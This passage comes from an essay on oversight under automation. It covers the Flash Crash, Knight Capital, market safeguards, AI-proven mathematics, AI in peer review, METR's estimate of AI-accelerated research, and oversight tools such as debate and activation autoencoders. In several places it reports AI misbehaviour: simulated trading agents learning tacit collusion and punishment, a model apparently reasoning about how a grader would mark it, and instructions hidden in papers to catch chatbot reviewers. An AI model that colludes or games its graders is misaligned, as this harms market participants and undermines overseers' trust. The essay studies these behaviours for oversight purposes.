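The case also exposed how little the authorities knew about the market they policed. Bloomberg's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reports that a whistle-blower had to draw their attention to Sarao, and describes the investigators as "fairly naive" about electronic markets when he was arrested. Sarao then showed them videos of his own trading and taught them to recognise cheating in an order book, and the government reprogrammed its detection software. By January 2020 prosecutors had charged more than a dozen other people with spoofing. They asked the judge to spare Sarao further prison, and he received a year of home detention, as the Los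 Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported. The authorities became better overseers, but they learned a good deal of this from an offender, more than five years after the crash.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of one outdated piece of software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

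Knight had a program that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its computers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting step elsewhere, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete. They didn't test whether it still worked after the change.

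In July 2012 Knight installed new code for an upcoming trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the firm's eight servers. Knight had no written rule requiring a second person to check the work.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing Knight staff about an error called "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, the eighth server started repeatedly sending orders for customer requests it had already filled.

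Senior staff at Knight noticed almost at once that a huge position was building up, but they couldn't tell where it came from. It appeared in an account that collected unmatched trades from several sources. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no program enforced it. The firm's main monitoring tool relied on people to watch it, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

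The technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven working servers, but this exposed the old Power Peg code on those servers too and made the problem worse. By the time Knight stopped the orders, about 45 minutes after the fault began, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. The eventual losses came to about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

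As in the situation Bainbridge described, Knight's automatic system was failing and its staff understood too little to take over safely. The firm had also lost some institutional memory, since nobody involved seems to have realised that the old code was still there and no longer worked. Staff would have needed less knowledge to switch everything off first, but they had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system.

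### A rule was already in force

The SEC already had a rule meant to prevent this kind of failure. Its market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits before they reach an exchange. Knight had been subject to the rule for about a year.

Knight's staff had checked the firm's compliance by listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. They concluded that Knight satisfied the rule, but they didn't ask what would happen if the program that sent orders to exchanges malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the yearly certificate, which by mistake stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying.

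Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added a check of the test data to a checklist, but didn't consider whether its other systems could send bad orders. The SEC criticised the firm for making only changes that would prevent the same mistake.

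The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule, after Knight had merged with another trading firm. The case somewhat supports the view that institutions learn from failure, because regulators had identified the danger in advance and could punish the firm afterwards. But the SEC relied on firms to assess their own controls, and Knight's staff had assessed theirs without finding the gap.

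### What regulators built, and how long it took

Regulators added some protections quickly and others very slowly.

| Protection | When it took effect | Time since the Flash Crash |
|---|---|---|
| Trading pauses for single stocks, across all exchanges | June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Controls on brokers' orders before they reach an exchange | July 2011 | 14 months |
| Price limits for single stocks | April 2013 | Nearly 3 years |
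| Brokers' reports to a single record of orders | June 2020 | 10 years |

The first pauses stopped trading in a large company's shares on every exchange for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. Pausing every exchange at once addressed the problem of orders moving from a paused exchange to an open one. The exchanges already had the computers and the legal authority, so they could act within weeks. The SEC had proposed the controls on brokers in January 2010, before the crash, which helps explain how it could adopt them that year. The later price limits prevent trades too far from a stock's recent average price and trigger a pause if the price stays at the limit.

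The single record of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), took much longer. The SEC proposed it within three weeks of the crash, and in July 2012 it required the exchanges to build it. The exchanges had to agree on a plan and hire a contractor, which missed its deadline in 2017 and lost the job in 2019. Brokers didn't finish reporting information about their customers until 2024. A regulator that needed the CAT to understand the next failure would have waited a decade for most of it.

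According to *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* (Doherty, 2026), the CAT covers shares and options. It doesn't cover futures, so if another crash began in E-mini futures, investigators would still have to combine CAT data with the CFTC's.

Regulators are now reducing the data kept in the stock audit trail. Since January 2026, brokers no longer have to report customers' names, addresses, birth years or Social Security numbers, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy* (2026). This protects customers' privacy if someone steals the data, but adds a step when an investigator needs to identify a trader. The exchanges may also delete data more than three years old, as RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) reports. Sarao was arrested almost five years after the Flash Crash. If a similar case involving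 shares took as long to surface, the older records might already have been deleted.

Cost is the main reason for the cuts. The exchanges budgeted more than $248 million for the CAT in 2025, compared with a 2016 estimate of $55.8 million, and later approved a budget of about $156 million, according to PolicyRisk (2026). In July 2025 a federal court struck down the CAT's funding arrangement but put the ruling on hold while the SEC studied the costs. A trading firm and an industry group had sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). In March 2026 the SEC approved a replacement that charges fees based on the number of shares traded.

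In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it and fund it with money from Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The public can comment until 25 January 2027. One owner could probably decide faster than 29, but the CAT would then depend on Congress's willingness to fund it. An institution can therefore spend ten years acting on a lesson and still have to defend the result after memories of the failure have faded.

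### How trading halts have performed

The trading pause seemed to help during the Flash Crash, since the E-mini began to recover straight after its five-second halt. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that traders may also have returned because they could finally tell which prices were out of date. Reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began marking the reports as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. The researchers call this explanation preliminary, and the pause and the labels may both have mattered.

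The new single-stock halts had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened with a sharp fall. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares. The halts prevented trades at absurd prices like Accenture's one cent. But traders value such a fund by the shares it owns, and they struggled to do so while some of those shares were halted. Some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. Exchanges later changed how they reopen a stock after a halt.

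In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, and each time all US share trading stopped for 15 minutes. Regulators had lowered the threshold from 10% after the Flash Crash, when the market-wide halt hadn't triggered. Trading resumed in an orderly way, and an industry group that reviewed the events concluded that the halts had worked as intended. Prices often kept falling afterwards, but this doesn't mean the halts failed, because investors had real bad news to respond to and the halts only gave them time to do so. Nobody can know how the market would have behaved without the halts.

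Automated trading halts can also spread or cause disruption, so someone needs to oversee them too. When the pound fell about 9% within minutes in October 2016, a pause in sterling futures trading in Chicago seems to have made things worse, because some currency dealers relied on futures prices and stopped trading without them. In June 2024, faulty software published wrong price limits for US shares and triggered halts in about 40 stocks. Berkshire Hathaway briefly appeared to have lost 99% of its value, and the exchange had to cancel trades.

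### Programs that learn

The programs behind the Flash Crash and Knight's losses followed rules that people had written. Trading firms are now adopting programs that learn from data, which could fail in less familiar ways. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that such programs might learn to make market stress more likely because they profit from it, without anyone intending this. It also warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and then all try to sell at once. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, found that many of these authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI and lacked comparable data. It was also concerned that financial firms depend heavily on a few AI suppliers. These warnings are based mostly on reasoning about how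 the technology works.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a 2025 paper by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, describes simulations of a market in which several trading programs received private information about an asset's value. Each program tried different trades, tracked its earnings, and came to favour the trades that earned the most. Competing hard would have quickly moved the price close to the asset's true value, leaving little profit for any of them. Instead, the programs learned to trade cautiously, and all earned more than they would have under competition, even though they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

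The programs reached this result in two ways, depending on how much random trading others did. When there was little, the programs learned a kind of punishment. If the price suggested that one program had traded aggressively, the others did the same for a while, which wiped out its gain. When there was a lot, punishment was unnecessary. A program that traded aggressively would sometimes lose heavily through bad luck, then avoid that strategy before trying it often enough to learn that it was profitable on average. All the programs learned this way, so they all made the same mistake, which was profitable for them as a group.

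The simulations are good evidence that programs can collude without an agreement, but much weaker evidence that they do so in real markets, where firms use many different methods and people change the programs often. If they do, the protections built since 2010 would do little to stop it. Prices wouldn't crash, so no halt would trigger, and each order would pass a broker's controls. The CAT would record all the trades, but competition law usually requires an agreement between people, and there wouldn't be one. Regulators might have to test the programs in a simulated market, for which they would need staff who understand how the programs learn and access to the programs.

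### What other institutions lack

Three features of markets made these failures easier to survive and study than many AI failures would be.

Exchanges can stop trading for five seconds or fifteen minutes with little harm. Most trading goes through a small number of exchanges and brokers, so regulators know where to put the controls. A benefits agency cannot pause its work with so little harm, and nobody can pause every copy of an AI model that criminals have downloaded.

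Exchanges also automatically record every order, timed to a fraction of a second, yet investigators still needed months to explain the Flash Crash. An organisation that keeps only an AI agent's final answers, and not the steps the agent took, would have much less to work with. It can arrange to record those steps before anything goes wrong, and the history of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) suggests it should start early.

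Exchanges can sometimes cancel trades and give people their money back. After Knight's failure, however, they cancelled trades in only six of the 154 affected stocks, and the firm had to bear the rest of the loss. Nobody can undo the release of a dangerous virus or take back stolen secrets, so for harms like these regulators would need working controls before the first serious failure.

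## What happens to understanding when research is automated

Investigators took months to explain the Flash Crash, even though they had complete records of the orders and could ask the people who wrote the trading programs. AI systems that do research may produce results that work but that nobody can explain. This matters less for oversight if people can check a result without understanding it.

Automating research could weaken oversight in three ways. Fewer people may understand the results, those who do may have less time to check them, and outsiders may not see the evidence. These problems need different remedies, since training more experts doesn't help a regulator if a company withholds its data. In mathematics, the main problem so far is that too few people understand the results, while AI laboratories could face all three problems at once.

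### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. There are far too many possible groups to try them all, but anyone can confirm a proposed group by checking its 44,850 pairs. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. Fortnow doesn't expect a person or a machine to settle it in his lifetime.

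In November 2026 Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, called VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. If the first row is $a, b$ and the second is $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. In larger tables, both have one term for every way of choosing one number from each row and column. For a table with 20 rows, each has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ terms. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody had found one for the permanent.

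Anthropic proved that no comparable shortcut exists. For large tables with $n$ rows, any method built from additions and multiplications needs at least

$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

steps, where $c$ is a positive constant. A method is efficient in this theory if it needs at most about $n^k$ steps for some fixed $k$. Since $n^k = 2^{k \log n}$, and $c(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually exceeds $k \log n$ whatever $k$ is, no efficient method can compute the permanent.

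The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The author writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. An employee of Harmonic, whose AI system writes Lean proofs, mentioned this requirement in the forum thread *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*. Suppose a Lean file is meant to state that VP ≠ VNP, where VP is the class of formulas that efficient methods can compute and VNP is a class that includes the permanent. If the file defined VNP so broadly that it contained every formula, the two classes would differ for a reason mathematicians have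 known for decades, and Lean would accept a proof of this easy fact as a proof of VP ≠ VNP. Someone who knows the subject has to read the definitions to rule this out.

Checking a result in Lean takes far less work than reading the proof. Levent Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has 17 million lines. A person reading one line a second, eight hours a day, would need 590 days to finish it. Because Lean checks the proof, they need to read only the statement, its definitions and any extra assumptions.

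### Correct results that few people understand

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, it is computationally hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximations. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, writes in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (2026) that she then spent weeks doing almost nothing but trying to understand the proof, with help from colleagues and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

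At first, she thought nobody could read the paper without AI help. It used earlier work without explaining how it got around known obstacles, and many of its citations were irrelevant. By the end of the month, she could explain the central idea at a whiteboard and had found parts that might be useful elsewhere. People can therefore learn from a proof they didn't write, but it takes time. If one expert spent three weeks on each of the 372 results, the work would take more than 20 years. OpenAI's model took about three hours on average for each problem it solved. Many of the proofs may be easier to understand, and many mathematicians are studying them, but people still understand proofs far more slowly than the model produces them.

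The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people had understood almost none of the proofs. Only some had Lean versions, and a sign error led to the retraction of one result, on the Hodge conjecture. Even experts close to a problem may accept a proof before they understand it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen presumes that an AI proof extending his 2016 theorem is correct, because it supposedly has a Lean version, but he expects to need time to understand it.

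Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, who write the blog Computational Complexity together, discussed whether people should still read proofs. Fortnow said he couldn't get excited about reading new ones, because Lean had checked most of them and a mathematician who wanted to prove something similar could ask ChatGPT to adapt the proof. Gasarch still wanted to read proofs for his own enlightenment. They agreed that people should know how to prove simple things, and Fortnow added "maybe a few tougher things as well".

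Fortnow's account of VP ≠ VNP gives a better reason to keep experts. Within about a day of the release, he had explained the outline of the proof and warned readers that the result doesn't settle P versus NP. It covers only methods that use addition and multiplication, and ordinary computers can do more. Lean can confirm a theorem, but someone has to understand it to know where it applies. The same would be true of a proof that an AI system is secure, because it would protect people only against the kinds of attack covered by its definitions.

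How companies release results affects who comes to understand them. OpenAI published proofs before anyone had digested them, and mathematicians were left racing to explain them for little credit. Anthropic instead paid two computer scientists, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, to write a readable account of a result before announcing it. Aaronson sees a drawback here too, because a private company chooses who explains its AI's work. OpenAI's mathematical advisers called its release "the beginning, not the completion" of human understanding. They also wanted mathematicians to have the tools and freedom to pursue their own questions, rather than only study what AI laboratories produce.

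Universities could preserve understanding by rewarding it. A group of theoretical computer scientists has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test how well the candidate understands them, for example in a blackboard talk. Fortnow thinks this is reasonable advice. A long list of papers used to be some evidence that their author understood the subject, but it is much weaker evidence when AI can write the proofs.

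### Research without a proof checker

A Lean file contains everything a computer needs to check a proof, but a paper about an experiment only reports what happened. If researchers write that a drug lowered blood pressure by eight points, software can check their arithmetic but not whether they measured the patients properly or left some out. Other scientists have to judge whether the report is believable, and sometimes repeat the experiment.

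Much of that judgement happens in peer review, where other researchers read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. AI now writes part of what they read. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) looked for words that suddenly became common after chatbots appeared, and estimated that authors used AI on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Many may have used it only to improve their English, so the figure is weak evidence of how well they understood their research.

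AI has also written whole papers. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One scored highly enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it. Workshops accept weaker papers than main conferences do, and three papers are too few to measure a success rate, but reviewers could evidently mistake an AI system's paper for competent human work.

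Reviewers use AI too. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, had classified 21% of about 76,000 reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference as entirely AI-written, compared with 1% of the submitted papers. In 2026, the organisers of another conference, ICML, hid instructions in the papers to make chatbots use particular phrases. They caught about 500 reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to, and who were responsible for around 1% of all reviews. The organisers rejected 497 papers connected to these reviewers.

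The ICML figure is lower partly because the trap could catch only people who had promised not to use AI, then gave a chatbot the whole file and left the phrases in. The ICLR figure depends on the accuracy of Pangram's detector. Neither is a good estimate for science as a whole, since machine learning researchers probably use AI more than most scientists. But both suggest that some papers get fewer careful human readers than their authors and editors believe.

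Conference reviewers also miss errors that are easy to check. In January 2026 GPTZero, another detection company, reported finding at least 100 invented citations in 51 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. That is only about 1% of the papers, and an invented citation doesn't make a paper's main result wrong. But anyone could have found these errors by looking up the references, which is much easier than judging an experiment.

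AI can also encourage reviewers to do more. In a randomised trial covering 20,000 reviews at ICLR in 2025, an AI system gave some reviewers private comments on their drafts, such as a request to make a vague criticism more specific. About 27% of those who received comments revised their reviews, which became longer. The reviewers still had to read the paper and form a view first, which probably preserves more understanding than asking a chatbot for a finished review. However, the trial didn't measure their understanding of the papers.

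### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI research depends mostly on experiments, so it has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for its main results. A laboratory can find that a new training method raises a model's test scores without knowing why, or what else the method changed. Without that understanding, the laboratory may not know what else to test.

METR had unusual access to Anthropic when it estimated that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. The central figure comes from a combined score on many benchmarks (standard tests), which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before.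 The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that earlier tests may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's older models, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The speed-up therefore looks likely, but its size is uncertain, and it may not extend to work that is hard to score.

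METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that figure is exact, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without its help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw signs that it might soon.

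Estimates of how much AI helps individual employees measure something different. The forum essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made research engineering at leading companies about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and later about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has reported a fourfold productivity gain, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. Staff surveys are also poor evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its wording, and noted that people struggle to judge such speed-ups accurately.

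When AI speeds up coding, research as a whole speeds up less, as readers of an essay by METR's Thomas Kwa pointed out. Suppose a project takes 50 hours of coding and 50 hours of other work. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the project takes 55 hours instead of 100, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Even instant coding would only double the speed. The other work includes deciding what to build and checking whether it works, so once coding is fast, managers who want more speed will be tempted to shorten the checking.

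Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had not significantly sped up AI research from end to end, and concluded that people remained involved even though AI had automated some parts. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is good evidence that people were still taking part, but weaker evidence that they understood the code. An engineer could have steered a change by asking for it and accepting the result, without being able to explain it.

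A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because AI might be doing important work while progress stays at its old rate if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using the term loosely, or the situation may have changed since the report. People outside the company can't tell which of these explanations is right.

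### Less time to check, but more help

Some parts of oversight, such as interviewing people, negotiating access and agreeing on what the evidence means, take about as long as ever. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, it made as much progress during METR's eleven-week assessment there as it used to make in 22 weeks. At the rate METR estimates for AI in general, the length of software tasks that models can complete would have grown by about 60% during the assessment.

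Faster research could also produce more safety work. Suppose a laboratory has ten safety researchers and releases a model every six months, so each model gets 60 researcher-months of safety work. If AI doubles the speed of all research, the laboratory releases a model every three months. The ten researchers then spend 30 researcher-months on each model but work twice as fast, so each model gets as much safety work as before. If models still come out every three months but AI makes safety work only 1.5 times as fast, each model gets the equivalent of 45 researcher-months. The laboratory could raise that to 90 by doubling the safety team.

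Safety research may be harder to speed up because much of it is harder to score. For example, it is harder to measure a model's honesty when nobody is checking than its accuracy on a programming test. But AI could help by running more experiments or searching records for signs of bad behaviour. The outcome depends on how companies divide the gains between safety and making models more capable. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between the two. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion.

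Some of the extra safety research may be hard to understand. If AI wrote ten times as many safety studies, a team with the same number of readers would have to trust most of them without reading them closely. The team could use AI to sort and check the studies, but would then need to know how reliable that AI was.

### What outsiders can see

The public knows less about AI research at Anthropic than METR does, because of the company's redactions. METR was able to publish a table of what it had seen but couldn't discuss, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and forecasts. Readers know what kinds of evidence are missing but can't check the conclusion.

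Readers have to rely on METR's judgement and independence. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of the company's AI. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Disclosing these pressures helps readers judge the report but doesn't remove the pressures.

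Access can nevertheless reveal important differences between what a company tells the public and what it believes. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the report, it put the central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher (Markus Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). One of the company's indicators implied a figure of 1.97. The public statement was not clearly false, but it gave readers less reason than the private version to think the company was close to the limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

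A House of Commons committee has tried to get the missing evidence, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic refused to give it the full METR report, on the grounds that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) that the company accepted this made METR's work hard for others to verify. She added that its chief executive had called for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, to keep people involved in AI development.

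The secrecy could serve a safety purpose, since publishing methods that speed up AI research might leave everyone less time to prepare. It also protects Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous to publish. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. A confidential copy would let someone other than METR examine the evidence without making it public.

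If Anthropic agrees, the committee will need people who can interpret what they read. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about it.

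## Whether AI tools can make up for lost human skill

The proof checker Lean can confirm a theorem that nobody understands, but most work has no such checker. A tax examiner who has forgotten how to choose audits would have to rely on AI tools that look for mistakes and sometimes miss them. Whether these tools can replace lost skill depends partly on how many errors they catch and which ones they miss.

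### How much a tool could compensate

Suppose an examiner catches 60% of an AI system's errors, a tool catches 80%, and they miss errors independently. An error then gets past both 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of the time, so together they catch 92%. If years of relying on the tool halve the examiner's rate to 30%, an error gets past both 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of the time, so together they catch 86%. That is still far more than the 60% the examiner caught before the office had the tool.

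This changes if there are errors the tool can't see at all, perhaps because its developers built it from the same model as the system it checks. The examiner has to find those errors alone, so the catch rate for them halves from 60% to 30%. If a share $q$ of all errors is invisible to the tool, the tool and the weakened examiner together catch

$$0.86(1-q) + 0.30q = 0.86 - 0.56q$$

This drops below 60% once $q$ exceeds 0.26/0.56, or about 46%. Above that, the office would have done better with its original examiner and no tool.

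| Errors the tool can't see | Tool alone | Tool and skilled examiner | Tool and weakened examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 92% | 86% |
| 25% | 60% | 84% | 72% |
| 50% | 40% | 76% | 58% |
| 75% | 20% | 68% | 44% |

Losing the skill causes a drop of 6 points if the tool can detect every error and 18 points if it can detect half of them. The office may not know which case applies. If it tests the tool on errors that similar tools found in the past, the tool will look better than it is.

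The example also assumes that the examiner keeps looking when the tool finds nothing. If the examiner stops looking, the office catches only the errors that the tool catches. The office then does only as well as the original examiner if the tool can't detect 25% of errors, and worse if the tool can't detect a larger share.

### Critics that point out faults

In the simplest kind of AI-assisted oversight, one model produces an answer, a second model, the critic, looks for faults in it, and a person decides whether each fault is real. For example, a critic might report that a draft decision on a tax appeal ignores a deduction on page 12. An examiner needs much less skill to check page 12 than to notice the omission unaided. A critic that OpenAI tested on computer code in 2024 caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist.

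*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) applies the idea to fact-checking. People and an AI system judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Using the AI's verdicts when it was confident and people's verdicts for the rest was more accurate than using either alone. The researchers then tested ten forms of AI assistance on the sentences left to people. Assistance made people more accurate, but they relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They were better at judging when to trust it if it showed only search results and evidence.

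This is good evidence that a tool can help people check facts, and that it should give them material to judge rather than a conclusion. But if people check only the sentences the AI is unsure about, nobody looks at the ones where it is confident and wrong, so even a skilled fact-checker can't catch those errors.

Two other experiments were less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged answers from an AI system that they knew was usually but not always right. None of the methods tested gave an overall advantage, although arguments for both possible answers helped people when the AI was wrong. In the second experiment, people who researched a question online became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. They may have been looking for support for an answer they already expected to be right.

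The researchers also reanalysed data from an earlier, more optimistic study. They concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models learn more, and it would shrink faster if people were also losing knowledge. A positive result with today's experts may therefore be weak evidence of how well the same tool would work for their less experienced successors.

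An AI critic may also make people's judgements more alike. In a study described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after receiving the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings of one paper can't show whether the critique drew attention to the points that mattered or led everyone to overlook the same ones. An office that employs several examiners so that one will notice what another misses would lose some of that protection if they all began with the same critique.

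### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person judges which is right. Each model can point out flaws in the other's case, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. "AI Safety via Debate" proposed the method in 2018 in the hope that defending a false claim would be harder than refuting one.

In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate raised human judges' accuracy on questions about a story from 60% to 88%. But the judges hadn't read the story, and the debaters could quote from it. The debaters were therefore supplying missing information, which is easier than making up for missing skill.

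*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tests a situation closer to oversight. The researchers recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Some followed a debate between two AI systems, while others consulted a single AI adviser that argued for one side, an arrangement called consultancy.

| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
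|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Consultancy, mainstream views | 63.4% | 55.9% |

Judges were about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The gain over their unaided judgement, about seven points, is more useful to an institution deciding whether debate can replace lost skill. Debate removed less than a fifth of the judges' mistakes, and they still misjudged 30% of the claims. It also brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, while consultancy tended to make them more confident whether or not they were right. A single persuasive adviser could therefore leave an unskilled overseer worse off than having no adviser.

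The judges were members of the public rather than experts, so the result offers some hope for overseers who never acquired professional skill. But the claims had known answers, and both debaters could draw on a large public literature about them. A debate about whether a new model is safe might depend on evidence that neither debater has.

If people become poor judges, an institution might use an AI judge instead. In the same study, ordinary AI judges were right 69.8% of the time, about as often as people. AI judges told to adopt human-like beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. However, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is a reason for caution. It compared debate with consultancy, with discussions among two to four people, and with discussions between one person and two AI models. If its title is accurate and weaker models don't respond to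 good arguments as people do, a small, trusted model can't simply replace a person as the judge of a more capable one.

### Turning a model's internal activity into text

Interpretability tools examine what happens inside a model, while critics and debaters mostly work with what it writes. As a language model processes text, it represents that text as long lists of numbers called activations. These carry information that may never appear in the model's answer, but a person can't read them directly.

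Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a way to translate them. It uses two additional models:

1. A verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it in English.
2. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original list of numbers.
3. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt list is close to the original.

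A description that leaves out important information should make the activation harder to rebuild, so the verbaliser learns to include it. According to Anthropic, early descriptions are uninformative but become more useful as reconstruction improves. Its researchers used the tool while training Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model appeared to reason about how a grader would mark its work, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned a grader.

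An overseer doesn't have to know in advance what to look for, which could be a great help to someone with little experience. But it is hard to know when to believe the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that the autoencoders built for three Claude models recover about 0.6 to 0.8 of the variation in activations, where 1 would be a perfect reconstruction. This score compares lists of numbers and doesn't measure whether the description is true, so a false statement could raise the score if it happens to help the reconstructor.

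An earlier tool of this kind produced descriptions specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). But the tool did worse than linear probes, which are simple statistical classifiers, at classifying the same activations. To use a probe, however, someone must first decide which property it should detect and collect examples.

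### Testing the translations

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) is the most thorough test so far. It used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, and evaluated the translations on three tasks that resemble parts of an audit.

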